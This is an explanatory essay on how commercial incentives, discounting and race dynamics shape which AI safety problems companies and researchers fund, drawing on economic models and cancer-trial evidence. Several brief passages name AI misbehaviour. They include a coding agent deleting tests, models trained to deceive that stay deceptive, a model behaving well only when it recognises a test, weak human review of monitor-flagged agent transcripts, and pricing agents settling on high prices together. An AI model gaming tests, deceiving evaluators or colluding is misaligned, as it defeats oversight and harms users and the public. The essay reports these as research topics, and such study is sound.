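# How commercial and academic incentives shape which AI safety problems get attention

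## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is the work of finding out how AI systems could cause harm and preventing that harm. Most people who do it work for companies that build and sell AI systems (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), universities, governments, or non-profit groups that depend on donations. All of these employers reward some work more than other work, with money, promotion or reputation. Some people have long argued that the rewards at companies and universities direct effort towards safety problems that are immediate and profitable to fix, and leave too little for problems that are distant, philosophical or harmful mainly to outsiders.

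AI safety is a wider field than its public image suggests, and includes problems such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the term "AI safety" as belonging almost entirely to a small circle of non-profits that mainly fear an existential catastrophe.

In the 2000s a few small groups did most of the work on the risks of very capable AI. One of them, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was founded in 2000 and worked mainly on mathematics and philosophy. DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, both with safe AI as a stated aim, and the University of California, Berkeley opened a research centre on the subject in 2016. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training models to behave in ways human raters prefer. In 2022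 OpenAI used a version of it to make ChatGPT, a mass-market product. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic the year before as an AI safety and research company. Much of the research now takes place inside the firms whose products it concerns, so their incentives matter.

### The argument in premises

1. The rewards that companies and researchers work for (revenue, investment, jobs, publications, reputation) come soon, and they go to whoever earns them.
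2. Some safety work brings benefits that come late and go mostly to other people.
3. Effort follows rewards.
4. So companies and researchers supply too little of that work, unless someone with other motives does it.

A small calculation shows how this could happen without anybody being wicked or stupid. Suppose a safety project costs C and will bring the world a benefit B after T years. The company that pays for it gets only part of that benefit, its captured share s, and the rest goes to others. If the company discounts future money at a yearly rate r, it gains from the project only when

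s × B / (1 + r)^T > C.

In a made-up example, a project costs $10 million and yields a benefit of $100 million after 15 years, and a company captures half of that benefit. At a discount rate of 15%, its half is worth about $6 million today, so the company declines the project. If the benefit came immediately but the company captured only 5% of it, the company would be paying $10 million for $5 million, and it would decline again. Both projects are worth far more to the world than they cost, since even the slow one is worth about $64 million today at a discount rate of 3%. A doctoral student makes a similar calculation with publications instead of dollars. A problem that needs ten years of work is a poor choice for someone who must show results in five.

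Delay alone does not always deter investment. Companies fund drug research and chip factories that take many years to pay off because they expect to keep the proceeds. A long wait is a much greater obstacle when a company would also capture only a small share of the benefit.

The claim that effort follows rewards is also true only in general. Some people work on safety because they fear the outcome, whatever the job pays, and some funders have the "other motives" that the conclusion allows for. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical study from a European non-profit, puts Open Philanthropy's giving to alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. It also describes a British-led Alignment Project with money from governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropy. On this argument, then, we should expect a shortage only where such funders also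 give too little. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* offers a direct rival to the argument, claiming that AI investors gain when the public worries about distant extinction instead of present harm.

### Distance, who bears the harm, and visibility

The terms "distant", "public" and "obscure" describe separate things about a problem: how far off the harm is, who bears it, and how easily anyone can see or measure it. People who make the argument often speak of distant, public and obscure problems as if they were the same, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

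A harm can be distant in time without being hard to measure or falling on someone else. Suppose an AI system runs the cooling in a company's own data centre and saves power by working the pumps harder than their makers intended. The pumps will break down in ten years at the company's expense, and vibration sensors chart the wear month by month. The company has good reason to deal with this, and a planning department that looks ten years ahead will do so.

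Fraud with cloned voices is happening now, and the police can count the complaints. But a grandmother who loses her savings to a call that imitates her grandson's voice never bought the voice software, so her loss does not appear in the accounts of the firm that sold it. The obstacle here is the captured share, so better forecasting would not help.

When AI agents do subtly bad research for the company that runs them, the company bears the loss immediately, but the harm is hard to see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. It also reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to misbehave. Visibility matters to the argument because rewards depend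 on it. A manager cannot promote someone for preventing a fault that nobody can detect. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, calls problems "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand them and "illegible" if they cannot.

Expert opinion also suggests that AI harms can fall on people other than developers even when they are near in time. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. These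 are judgements, and vulnerability is only a rough guide to who would bear the harm. Still, the experts thought most of these risks could lead to catastrophe within about five years, so if companies neglect them, distance in time is a poor explanation.

### The kinds of safety work

The safety work closest to the product concerns what a chatbot tells its users. To reduce offensive answers, staff collect the prompts that draw slurs from a model and train it to respond differently. A common tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Other researchers study deployment-stage harm, meaning harm from AI products in use. They might track whether people who talk to a companion chatbot every night see less of their friends.

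Alignment means making a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers or users intend. An alignment researcher might ask why a coding agent deletes the tests when its user wanted a program that passes them. Some researchers build model organisms of misalignment, which are models trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test their methods on it. For example, they might train a model to lie about one topic and then see whether their lie detector catches it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, for example by tracing which parts of the network carry out an addition.

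Multi-agent safety covers harms that arise when AI systems interact. For example, two shops' pricing programs could settle on high prices together even though neither shop asked for that, and testing either program alone might not reveal the problem.

Proponents of safety by design want to build AI on principles that give theoretical reasons to expect safety, rather than test a finished system for faults. One candidate is a system that estimates whether statements are true and has no goals of its own in the world. Agent foundations, which is more abstract, is the mathematical and conceptual study of agency, goals and reasoning. One of its questions is how a program should reason about a world that contains the program itself.

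Philosophical problems have no agreed test of a right answer. Suppose a hospital's AI must rank patients for a scarce drug. One moral theory favours saving the most years of life, and another favours giving everyone an equal chance. How the AI should act when it is uncertain which theory is right is a philosophical problem, and so is whether an AI can be harmed. Practical proposals already depend on such questions. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that developers should train superintelligent systems to be very averse to risk and should pay them for their work. Philosophical problems can also be more immediate, since a hospital could have to decide how its AI should rank patients as soon as next week.

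### Why a low paper count does not show neglect

A problem is neglected when it gets less effort than its importance and tractability would justify. Showing neglect therefore requires an estimate of how much effort the problem deserves, as well as a count of the papers about it.

Suppose problem A is ten times as important as problem B, and work on both has the same diminishing returns. In a simple model where returns grow with the logarithm of effort, A should get ten times as much effort as B. If there are 200 papers on A and 50 on B, and the number of papers is proportional to effort, A gets only four times as much, so A is the neglected problem even though it has more papers.

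A small literature can also be appropriate, either because nobody knows how to make progress or because the work can wait. Wiblin remarks that the question of what a good world after superintelligence would look like has had surprisingly little attention from the people trying to build one. That may well be so, but it counts as neglect only if more thought now would help. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubts that it would for most of the philosophical questions that concern Wei Dai, because people can settle them later if they can still correct a highly capable AI after building it. Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) points to a difficulty with waiting, since people may then rely on AI advisers whose competence at philosophy is in doubt.

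Some work never reaches a journal or conference. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The assessment covered the pace of research rather than safety work specifically, but it shows how much a company can know that outsiders cannot count. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, covers a survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because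 those companies publish less and less at such venues. A count of papers from the same venues would have the same problem.

### What "long-horizon" means in late 2026

Here, a long-horizon problem is one whose main harm or solution people expect well after the decisions that fund work on it. The definition sets no fixed number of years, so a problem can stop being long-horizon simply because forecasts change. Two other senses of "long-term" don't suit an argument about incentives. Pundits use it to mean five or ten years, according to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), while the philosophers who defend longtermism have centuries or millennia in mind.

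They have changed a lot. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they saw an even chance of this was 2061 in the survey of 2016 and 2042 in the answers from December 2024, as Portfolio reports. (When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, so the wording matters enormously.)

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates. Its panel considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The median year for superforecasters,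 people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

The earliest dates are for a narrower milestone, the automation of AI research. Pistillo and colleagues write that the leading companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors, with no human involved, between 2027 and 2028. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), quotes METR's later November assessment that Anthropic's recent progress was about 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic had already warned in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed that threshold.

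Days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of this size by November below 4%.

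Others are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, which published richer data than Anthropic allowed METR to release, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. However, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress, especially superforecasters and the general public. This is some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it is weak evidence about when machines will outdo professionals at every desk job, since a forecaster can misjudge 18 months of progress and still be right about later obstacles.

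The forecasts range from 2027 for the automation of AI research, to about mid-century for AI that outperforms professionals at desk work, to as late as 2098 for the automation of every occupation. They differ so widely partly because they describe different events. If the earliest forecasts are right, problems that once seemed decades away fall within a company's current planning period. For example, the question of how an AI should weigh conflicting moral considerations stops looking purely academic once AI agents start deciding which experiments to run and which models to release.

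If the made-up project's benefit came in two years instead of 15, the company's half would be worth nearly $38 million today, so the company would fund it. It still wouldn't fund the project with the 5% captured share, however soon the benefit came. Short timelines therefore weaken the part of the argument that rests on delay, but not the parts about captured share and visibility. Even with short timelines, a problem can be long-horizon in the other sense of the definition. If the harm is two years away and the research needs ten, the solution will come long after the budget decision, and after the harm too.

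A near deadline does not guarantee effort on safety. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a company loses the most by holding back on automation when an early lead could become permanent. The companies expect to be in that situation once their models help build the next ones. A company that believes this has a new reason to care about safety, but it also has a stronger reason than ever to use its staff and computers to move faster.

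## Which safety work pays a company

### The company's calculation

The calculation so far has ignored the chance that a project fails. Research often fails, so a company should count only the benefit it can expect on average. The value of a safety project to the company that pays for it is then

value = (yearly discount factor)^years × chance of success × captured share × total benefit − cost.

The yearly discount factor is what a dollar due in one year is worth today. With a factor of 0.8, a company values $100 due in one year at $80, and $100 due in two years at $64. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a discount rate of 25% a year, and a factor of 0.98 to about 2%.

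In an invented example, a theoretical project costs $20 million and has a 10% chance of producing a $5 billion benefit in year 10. Its expected benefit is $500 million, of which the company captures 1%, or $5 million. If the company is impatient, with an annual discount factor of 0.8, that $5 million is worth only about $0.5 million today. The project is therefore worth about −$19.5 million to the company.

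A patient company with a discount factor of 0.98 would value the same 5 at about 4.1 today, and the project would still be worth about −15.9. But if the impatient company captured the whole benefit, the project would be worth about +33.7. The table also includes a captured share of 20%.

| Yearly discount factor | Company captures 1% | Company captures 20% | Company captures 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
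| 0.8 (impatient) | −19.5 | −9.3 | +33.7 |
| 0.98 (patient) | −15.9 | +61.7 | +388.5 |

In this example, the small captured share is a bigger obstacle to the project than impatience. The impatient company would need to capture about 37% of the benefit to fund the project, while the patient one would need only about 5%. If the share falls between those figures, a company's patience decides whether the work happens.

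Suppose the impatient company could instead spend its 20 on making its chatbot less rude. That project has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 100 after one year, and the company captures half of the benefit because customers pay more for a polite chatbot. The project is worth +4 to the company, so the company funds it. At a discount factor of 0.98, the chatbot project is worth about 39 to the world, a tenth of the roughly 389 that the theoretical project is worth.

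No company could estimate these numbers confidently for real research. The chance of success is especially hard to estimate for a philosophical problem, because even after the project ends, people may disagree about whether it succeeded. But managers still have to choose between projects, and the formula separates the reasons they might turn one down.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

How much a company captures depends on who will reward it for being safe. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, considered three incentives for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI:

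- **Reputation.** A company that people trust finds it easier to attract staff and customers, and safety work makes an embarrassing incident less likely. Microsoft suffered one when it launched Bing Chat and an alter ego called "Sydney" began threatening users.
- **Regulation.** Safety research can help a company comply with rules that exist or that it expects.
- **Usefulness.** Some safety research also makes the product better.

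Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of their analysis. All three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, but the researchers could not tell how such values would affect the choice of research topics, and they thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew. Their assessments are judgements from 2024 rather than measurements. They made them partly to account for research that companies do not publish.

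All three incentives favor RLHF, which researchers first developed as a safety technique. It makes chatbots less likely to insult people, which protects the company's reputation, and less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which regulators may prohibit. But companies benefit most because RLHF makes models far more helpful, and people will pay for a helpful model. Without this training, a language model tends to continue a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions of the same kind. After RLHF, it answers the question.

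The success of RLHF shows that safety work can turn out to be profitable, but companies won't necessarily fund the rest of the research on human feedback. RLHF works only as well as raters can judge the answers, and they may be unable to judge the work of a much more capable system. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of an AI criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. In 2024 debate was too undeveloped to improve any product, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods closer to RLHF, where the payoff was quicker and more certain. The commercial case for the harder methods has probably improved since then, because a company whose agents do long jobs that nobody reads through needs some way to check them.

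The commercial benefit of mechanistic interpretability is less obvious. Most customers will never notice it, though good work impresses the technical people a company wants to hire. It could also make products more useful, because engineers find it easier to improve a system they understand, but nobody knows in advance which improvements will follow. Regulation could either encourage or discourage the work. Several governments were considering requiring AI systems to explain some of their decisions. A company ahead in interpretability would find such rules easier to meet, but it might worry that its progress would encourage governments to introduce them sooner. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that the interest in interpretability may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to commercial incentives in general.

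Safety by design offers a company much less. The research is speculative and slow, so it attracts little public attention, and a government can hardly order companies to make a theoretical breakthrough. It is also unlikely to improve current products while existing methods keep working, and a demonstrably safe system may at first be less capable than its competitors. In the formula, the number of years is high, while the chance of success and the captured share are low. Research with little commercial incentive can still get funding, though. The British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into one version of the idea.

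Some work on multi-agent safety, by contrast, could be useful quite soon, because a company that sells AI agents wants them to work well with other agents. But when several companies' systems cause harm together, it may be unclear whom to blame. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a fall that briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market. If no single developer is clearly responsible for such an event, none loses much reputation, and regulators will struggle to write a rule that assigns the duty to prevent it. Rival companies might also have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets.

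In the earlier example of two shops' pricing programs, the software company has a commercial incentive to fix only some faults. If the programs crash each other, the shops complain and the company fixes the fault. But if the programs settle on high prices, the shops make more money at the shoppers' expense. Fixing this would hurt the company's customers, so the company could even lose money by doing it.

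### When finding a flaw costs money

Research that uncovers a flaw can also expose a company to legal trouble. Delaney and colleagues raise this point about model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. If such research shows that a company knew its products might be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong. The findings might also encourage new regulation, and news that a company builds deceptive models on purpose might alarm the public.

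Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a study of whether a model deceives its users costs $1 million. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that it will later be sued over an accident, and that proof that it already knew of the problem would add $40 million to the damages. The study therefore adds $2 million in expected damages, which brings its expected cost to $3 million.

If the study leads to a fix, the accident becomes less likely and the company may save more than it spent. The risk of being held liable for a known flaw therefore discourages research more when researchers are likely to find the flaw long before anyone can fix it. Some research on deception fits this description, including work cited by Delaney and colleagues in which deceptive models generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Ignorance is not a complete defence, since a court can ask what a careful company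 should have known. The deterrent is evidently not overwhelming, because researchers at Anthropic pioneered this line of work.

A company can also have a strong incentive to study a problem but only a weak one to study it well. Safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, help a company satisfy regulators and reassure the public. But a company that designs its own tests benefits if they are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues point out that hiring outsiders only partly solves this, since outsiders may get more business by offering easier tests.

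### How a race makes a patient company impatient

Competition can make a company act as if it cared much less about the future than its owners do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies developing AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. If it spends more, it reaches the second point sooner, but safety researchers have less time to learn how to control the system. A catastrophe at any of the companies would destroy the future profits of all three.

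The companies discount the future at only 3% a year, or 0.25% a month. If all of them arrive a month later, each one's expected payoff falls by just that 0.25%. But half of everything at stake is a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives before its rivals. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. If a company arrives a month later and its rivals do not, its lower chance of winning the prize reduces its expected payoff by about another 2.5%.

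A month's delay therefore costs the company 2.75% instead of 0.25%. Over a year, this lowers its effective discount factor from about 0.97 to about 0.72, as if its owners demanded a return of nearly 40% a year instead of 3%. This applies only to work that delays a company relative to its rivals, and only until someone wins the prize. Much safety research can cause such a delay because it uses chips and engineers that the company could have used for its next model.

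Most of the extra 2.5% doesn't benefit the world, because raising one company's chance of winning the prize lowers another's. *Distributional Competition* (2026), a mathematical study of contests, makes the same distinction for patent races, where a firm values the whole prize but society gains only from getting the discovery sooner.

In Gan's model, each company also counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because it has only a third of the industry's profits to lose. It will accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the risk summed over the whole period) by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule slowed all three companies together, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

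| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early does not help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 69 months | 6% |

If the companies still compete for the prize but each counts all the hazard its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe is 33%. Either change helps a great deal because the two forces multiply each other. The common rule in this model maximises only the companies' joint payoff and leaves out everyone else's losses, so the companies would choose to go much more slowly out of self-interest if they could all be held to it.

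The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed. We can't learn from the model how hard real companies race, but it does show that if they race that hard despite such a risk, ordinary impatience falls far short of explaining it.

Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, so the companies choose only their speed. When he makes every company use 25% for safety instead, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Better safety research has a similar effect. If researchers learned 25% more from each month of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but the racing companies use part of the gain to go faster, so it falls only to 66%.

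In other models, companies can cut safety directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an influential 2016 model in which a company can skimp on safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages its rivals to do the same. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), this could continue until winning is barely worth the risk even for the winner. There is a little behavioural evidence too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a simplified two-player race made unsafe choices when they fell behind. A game is very different from a company with a board and lawyers, but the result suggests that the leader's caution may be a poor guide to what the company in second place will do.

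### Patient companies and safer products

Companies can respond to incentives and still plan far ahead, as successful drug companies and chip makers often do. A determined leader can protect work that will take five years to benefit the company. Such a leader may see safety research as preparation for problems the company will face later, or as a way to attract talented people and look responsible to governments.

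This is a good reply to the claim that companies cannot see beyond the next quarter. It applies to problems where the company will eventually get much of the benefit, which may include interpretability. But a leader can protect only a limited number of such projects, and the rest of the company tends to return to work that is rewarded this year. Patience also does little for a project if the company would capture only a tiny share of the benefit, as the invented example showed.

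Patience may not stop a race either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep developing a technology until they choose to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits grows as the technology advances. A company keeps going as long as another step would raise its profits by a larger proportion than the risk it adds. Greater patience raises the value of the extra profits and the profits at risk by the same proportion. The discount rate therefore cancels out, and it doesn't appear in either of the paper's limits on how far the technology goes when each company can see immediately that the other has stopped.

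Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, companies can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. A lower discount rate does favour restraint here, because a company that waits will find the technology safer. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since a company that cheats can then build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Both papers are about how fast companies go, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* nobody has to decide whether to pay for the safety research.

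AI executives' statements are consistent with the idea that rivalry is a bigger obstacle to a pause than impatience. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Such statements are easy to make because they commit no one to anything, but Amodei also said that the difficulty was getting an enforceable agreement.

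Another reply is that safer products sell. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays the penalty. Agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, so the supplier profits from safety even though it bears none of the cost of accidents. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

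The supplier may still spend too little on safety because it negotiates a separate fee with each agency and keeps only part of the value its safety work creates. If the agencies pay by subscription, its share depends on its bargaining power, so a supplier with half the bargaining power keeps half the value. The agencies might all gain by paying for a safer model together, but they don't reach that deal when they negotiate separately. Larger fines for accidents would increase spending on the model's safety but reduce the companies' profits.

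Tsoy's result supports the view that the market solves many everyday safety problems. A company has a strong incentive to reduce rude answers, unqualified advice and invented facts, because its customers notice them and can go elsewhere. But Tsoy considers only errors that extra safety training reduces in a predictable way, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The incentive also depends on what buyers can see. A travel agency, for example, can count complaints about a model but can't tell whether it behaves well only during tests.

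Sales and patience also don't solve the problem of harm to people outside the market, especially when the harm is enormous. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a disaster would destroy it along with $99 trillion of other people's wealth. Preventing the disaster would save the company $1 trillion, so it would capture 1% of the benefit. That gives it a strong incentive to spend money on safety. But unless its managers care about more than the company's value, they will stop once another dollar prevents less than $100 of expected harm, even before any discounting. For the world as a whole, the spending would be worthwhile until another dollar prevented only $1 of expected harm.

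## Evidence from medicine and academic science that incentives steer research

According to the value formula, a company turns down research that pays off late or mostly benefits others. It is hard to tell from AI alone whether real companies and researchers behave this way. A count of papers can show that few people study multi-agent safety, but not whether the cause is scarce funding, the difficulty of the problem or a lack of interest. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where the rewards differ and little else does, and medicine offers several. Some cancers kill faster than others, so trials of their treatments finish sooner, and some biologists have much more patient funders than colleagues with similar records do.

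### Cancer trials and the patent clock

An American patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies usually file as soon as they discover a compound, because a rival might otherwise patent it first. They then spend years on clinical trials before they can sell the drug, and every year of trials uses up a year of protection.

For most cancers, regulators want evidence that a drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longest for the patients who survive longest. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company funded a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, funded an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

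A simplified version of their model shows how strongly the patent clock favours the shorter trial. Suppose trials take t years and cheap copies remove all the company's profit once the patent expires. Let δ be the yearly discount factor, which here also allows for the chance that a better drug comes along. The company then has the market to itself for this share of the drug's useful life, with later years counting for less:

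share = 1 − δ^(20 − t).

If δ is 0.95, the share is 58% after a three-year trial but only 10% after an 18-year trial. (This ignores an American law that gives some companies back part of the time they spend on trials, up to five years.) If the patent clock started on the first day of sales instead, the share would be the same for every drug. A long trial would still make a drug less valuable, but equally so for the company and for society. The problem is worse if the company is more impatient than society. If the company used a discount factor of about 0.90 while society used 0.95, the company's exclusive years would be worth only 36% of the drug's useful life as society values it after a three-year trial, and 4% after an 18-year trial.

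Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived.

| Whom the trials enrolled | Share surviving five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose cancer had returned | Generally low | 17,679 |
| Patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Patients whose cancer had spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
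| Patients whose cancer had not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People in prevention trials | Not applicable | About 500 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for the number of patients, and when they compared stages of the same cancer.

The shortage of trials could have another explanation, such as early cancers being harder to treat with drugs. Budish and colleagues tested this using surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for survival. Regulators accept blood-cell counts and similar measures for leukaemia and other blood cancers, so a trial can finish quickly even if the patients live for many years. If difficult science or weak demand explained the shortage, blood cancers with long survival should have one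 too, but they do not. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, so they don't seem to be easier to study. The researchers estimated from this comparison that shortening the wait for trial results by one year raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

However, a government that cared only about patients would also prefer quick results, so the researchers compared publicly and privately funded trials. Cancers with five-year survival rates 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. Sponsorship data were missing for about half of all trials, though. Public bodies may also have chosen long trials because companies avoided them, which would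 make the size of the difference harder to interpret but would still mean that companies were leaving a gap in long-term research.

Budish and colleagues estimated how many years of life would have been saved if survival from other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers. Their estimate was about 890,000 years among Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million. This figure includes all the years lost to slow trials, even where the delay would have discouraged a public-spirited funder, so we can't attribute all of it to companies' incentives.

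Later work has questioned the result without overturning it. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* argues that the trial registry is an unrepresentative subset of a larger one. That could distort the split between public and private trials, but it would explain the link with survival only if the registry disproportionately missed trials of patients with good prospects. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* claims to contradict the finding, because companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of these often survive for years. But these cancers are very common and have large markets, and Budish and colleagues had already accounted for market size. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, a more recent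 count, fits the original pattern better. It found that industry funded 75% of the trials, and that two-thirds of all the trials enrolled patients whom doctors no longer expected to cure.

### Product cycles instead of patents

AI companies have no patent clock of this kind. They rely heavily on secrecy and on being first, and they start to benefit commercially from a secret method when they use it in a product. In the cancer model, protection that starts at release does not favour short projects over long ones. A slow safety project at an AI company is therefore at less of a disadvantage than a slow cancer drug, unless a rival finds the same method in the meantime, which becomes more likely the longer the project takes.

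Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the cancer result came from patents and how much from impatient managers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to AI. The study is weak evidence about AI if patents were the main cause. If the cause was mostly impatience, the effect may be stronger at AI companies, since a race can make even a patient company act impatiently.

The two industries also work on different timescales. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of delays in medical research, gives one estimate of 10 to 17 years from discovering a drug to selling it. AI companies release new models every few months, so a five-year safety project has to compete with many rounds of work that could improve the next release. The project may also solve a problem with a type of model that nobody uses by the time it finishes. That risk lowers its value to society as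 well as to the company, so a company that declines the project for this reason isn't necessarily neglecting safety.

The finding about surrogate endpoints seems to apply more directly to AI safety. A company can measure in an afternoon how often its chatbot is rude, but it has no comparable test of whether a system will stay honest once it is more capable than the people checking it. An early test of honesty might therefore attract effort as blood-cell counts did, even if the test were a bad one. *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism*, a study of cancer trials, notes that most surrogate endpoints now in use have not been validated as predictors of survival or quality of life. If a model can recognise an honesty test and behave well only while taking it, a company could spend years improving the score without making the model more honest.

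Companies also have little reason to pay for research into which early measures are valid, because their rivals can use the results. Budish and colleagues give the example of the Framingham Heart Study, which the American government funded for decades. It identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease, and drug companies could then test heart drugs by measuring their effects on these factors. This problem doesn't depend on long trials using up a patent's term. No profit-seeking company would run an expensive trial of whether a particular exercise routine prevents heart disease, because anyone could then follow the routine for free. The same problem applies to a safety method that every AI developer can copy from a published paper.

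### What sponsors pay universities to study

Companies also influence research outside their own laboratories. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) searched three large databases for studies of how corporate sponsors affect the choice of research questions, and found 36. Nineteen compared the topics of sponsored and other work and showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. Seven drew on internal company documents, which described efforts to steer whole fields towards topics that would help the companies in court or in policy debates. The other ten asked researchers about their experiences.

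According to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, food companies typically sponsor studies of single nutrients rather than whole diets, which helps them market manufactured products. They also have reason to prefer some explanations of disease to others. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which 40% of food-industry projects looked at physical inactivity and only 10% at highly processed food.

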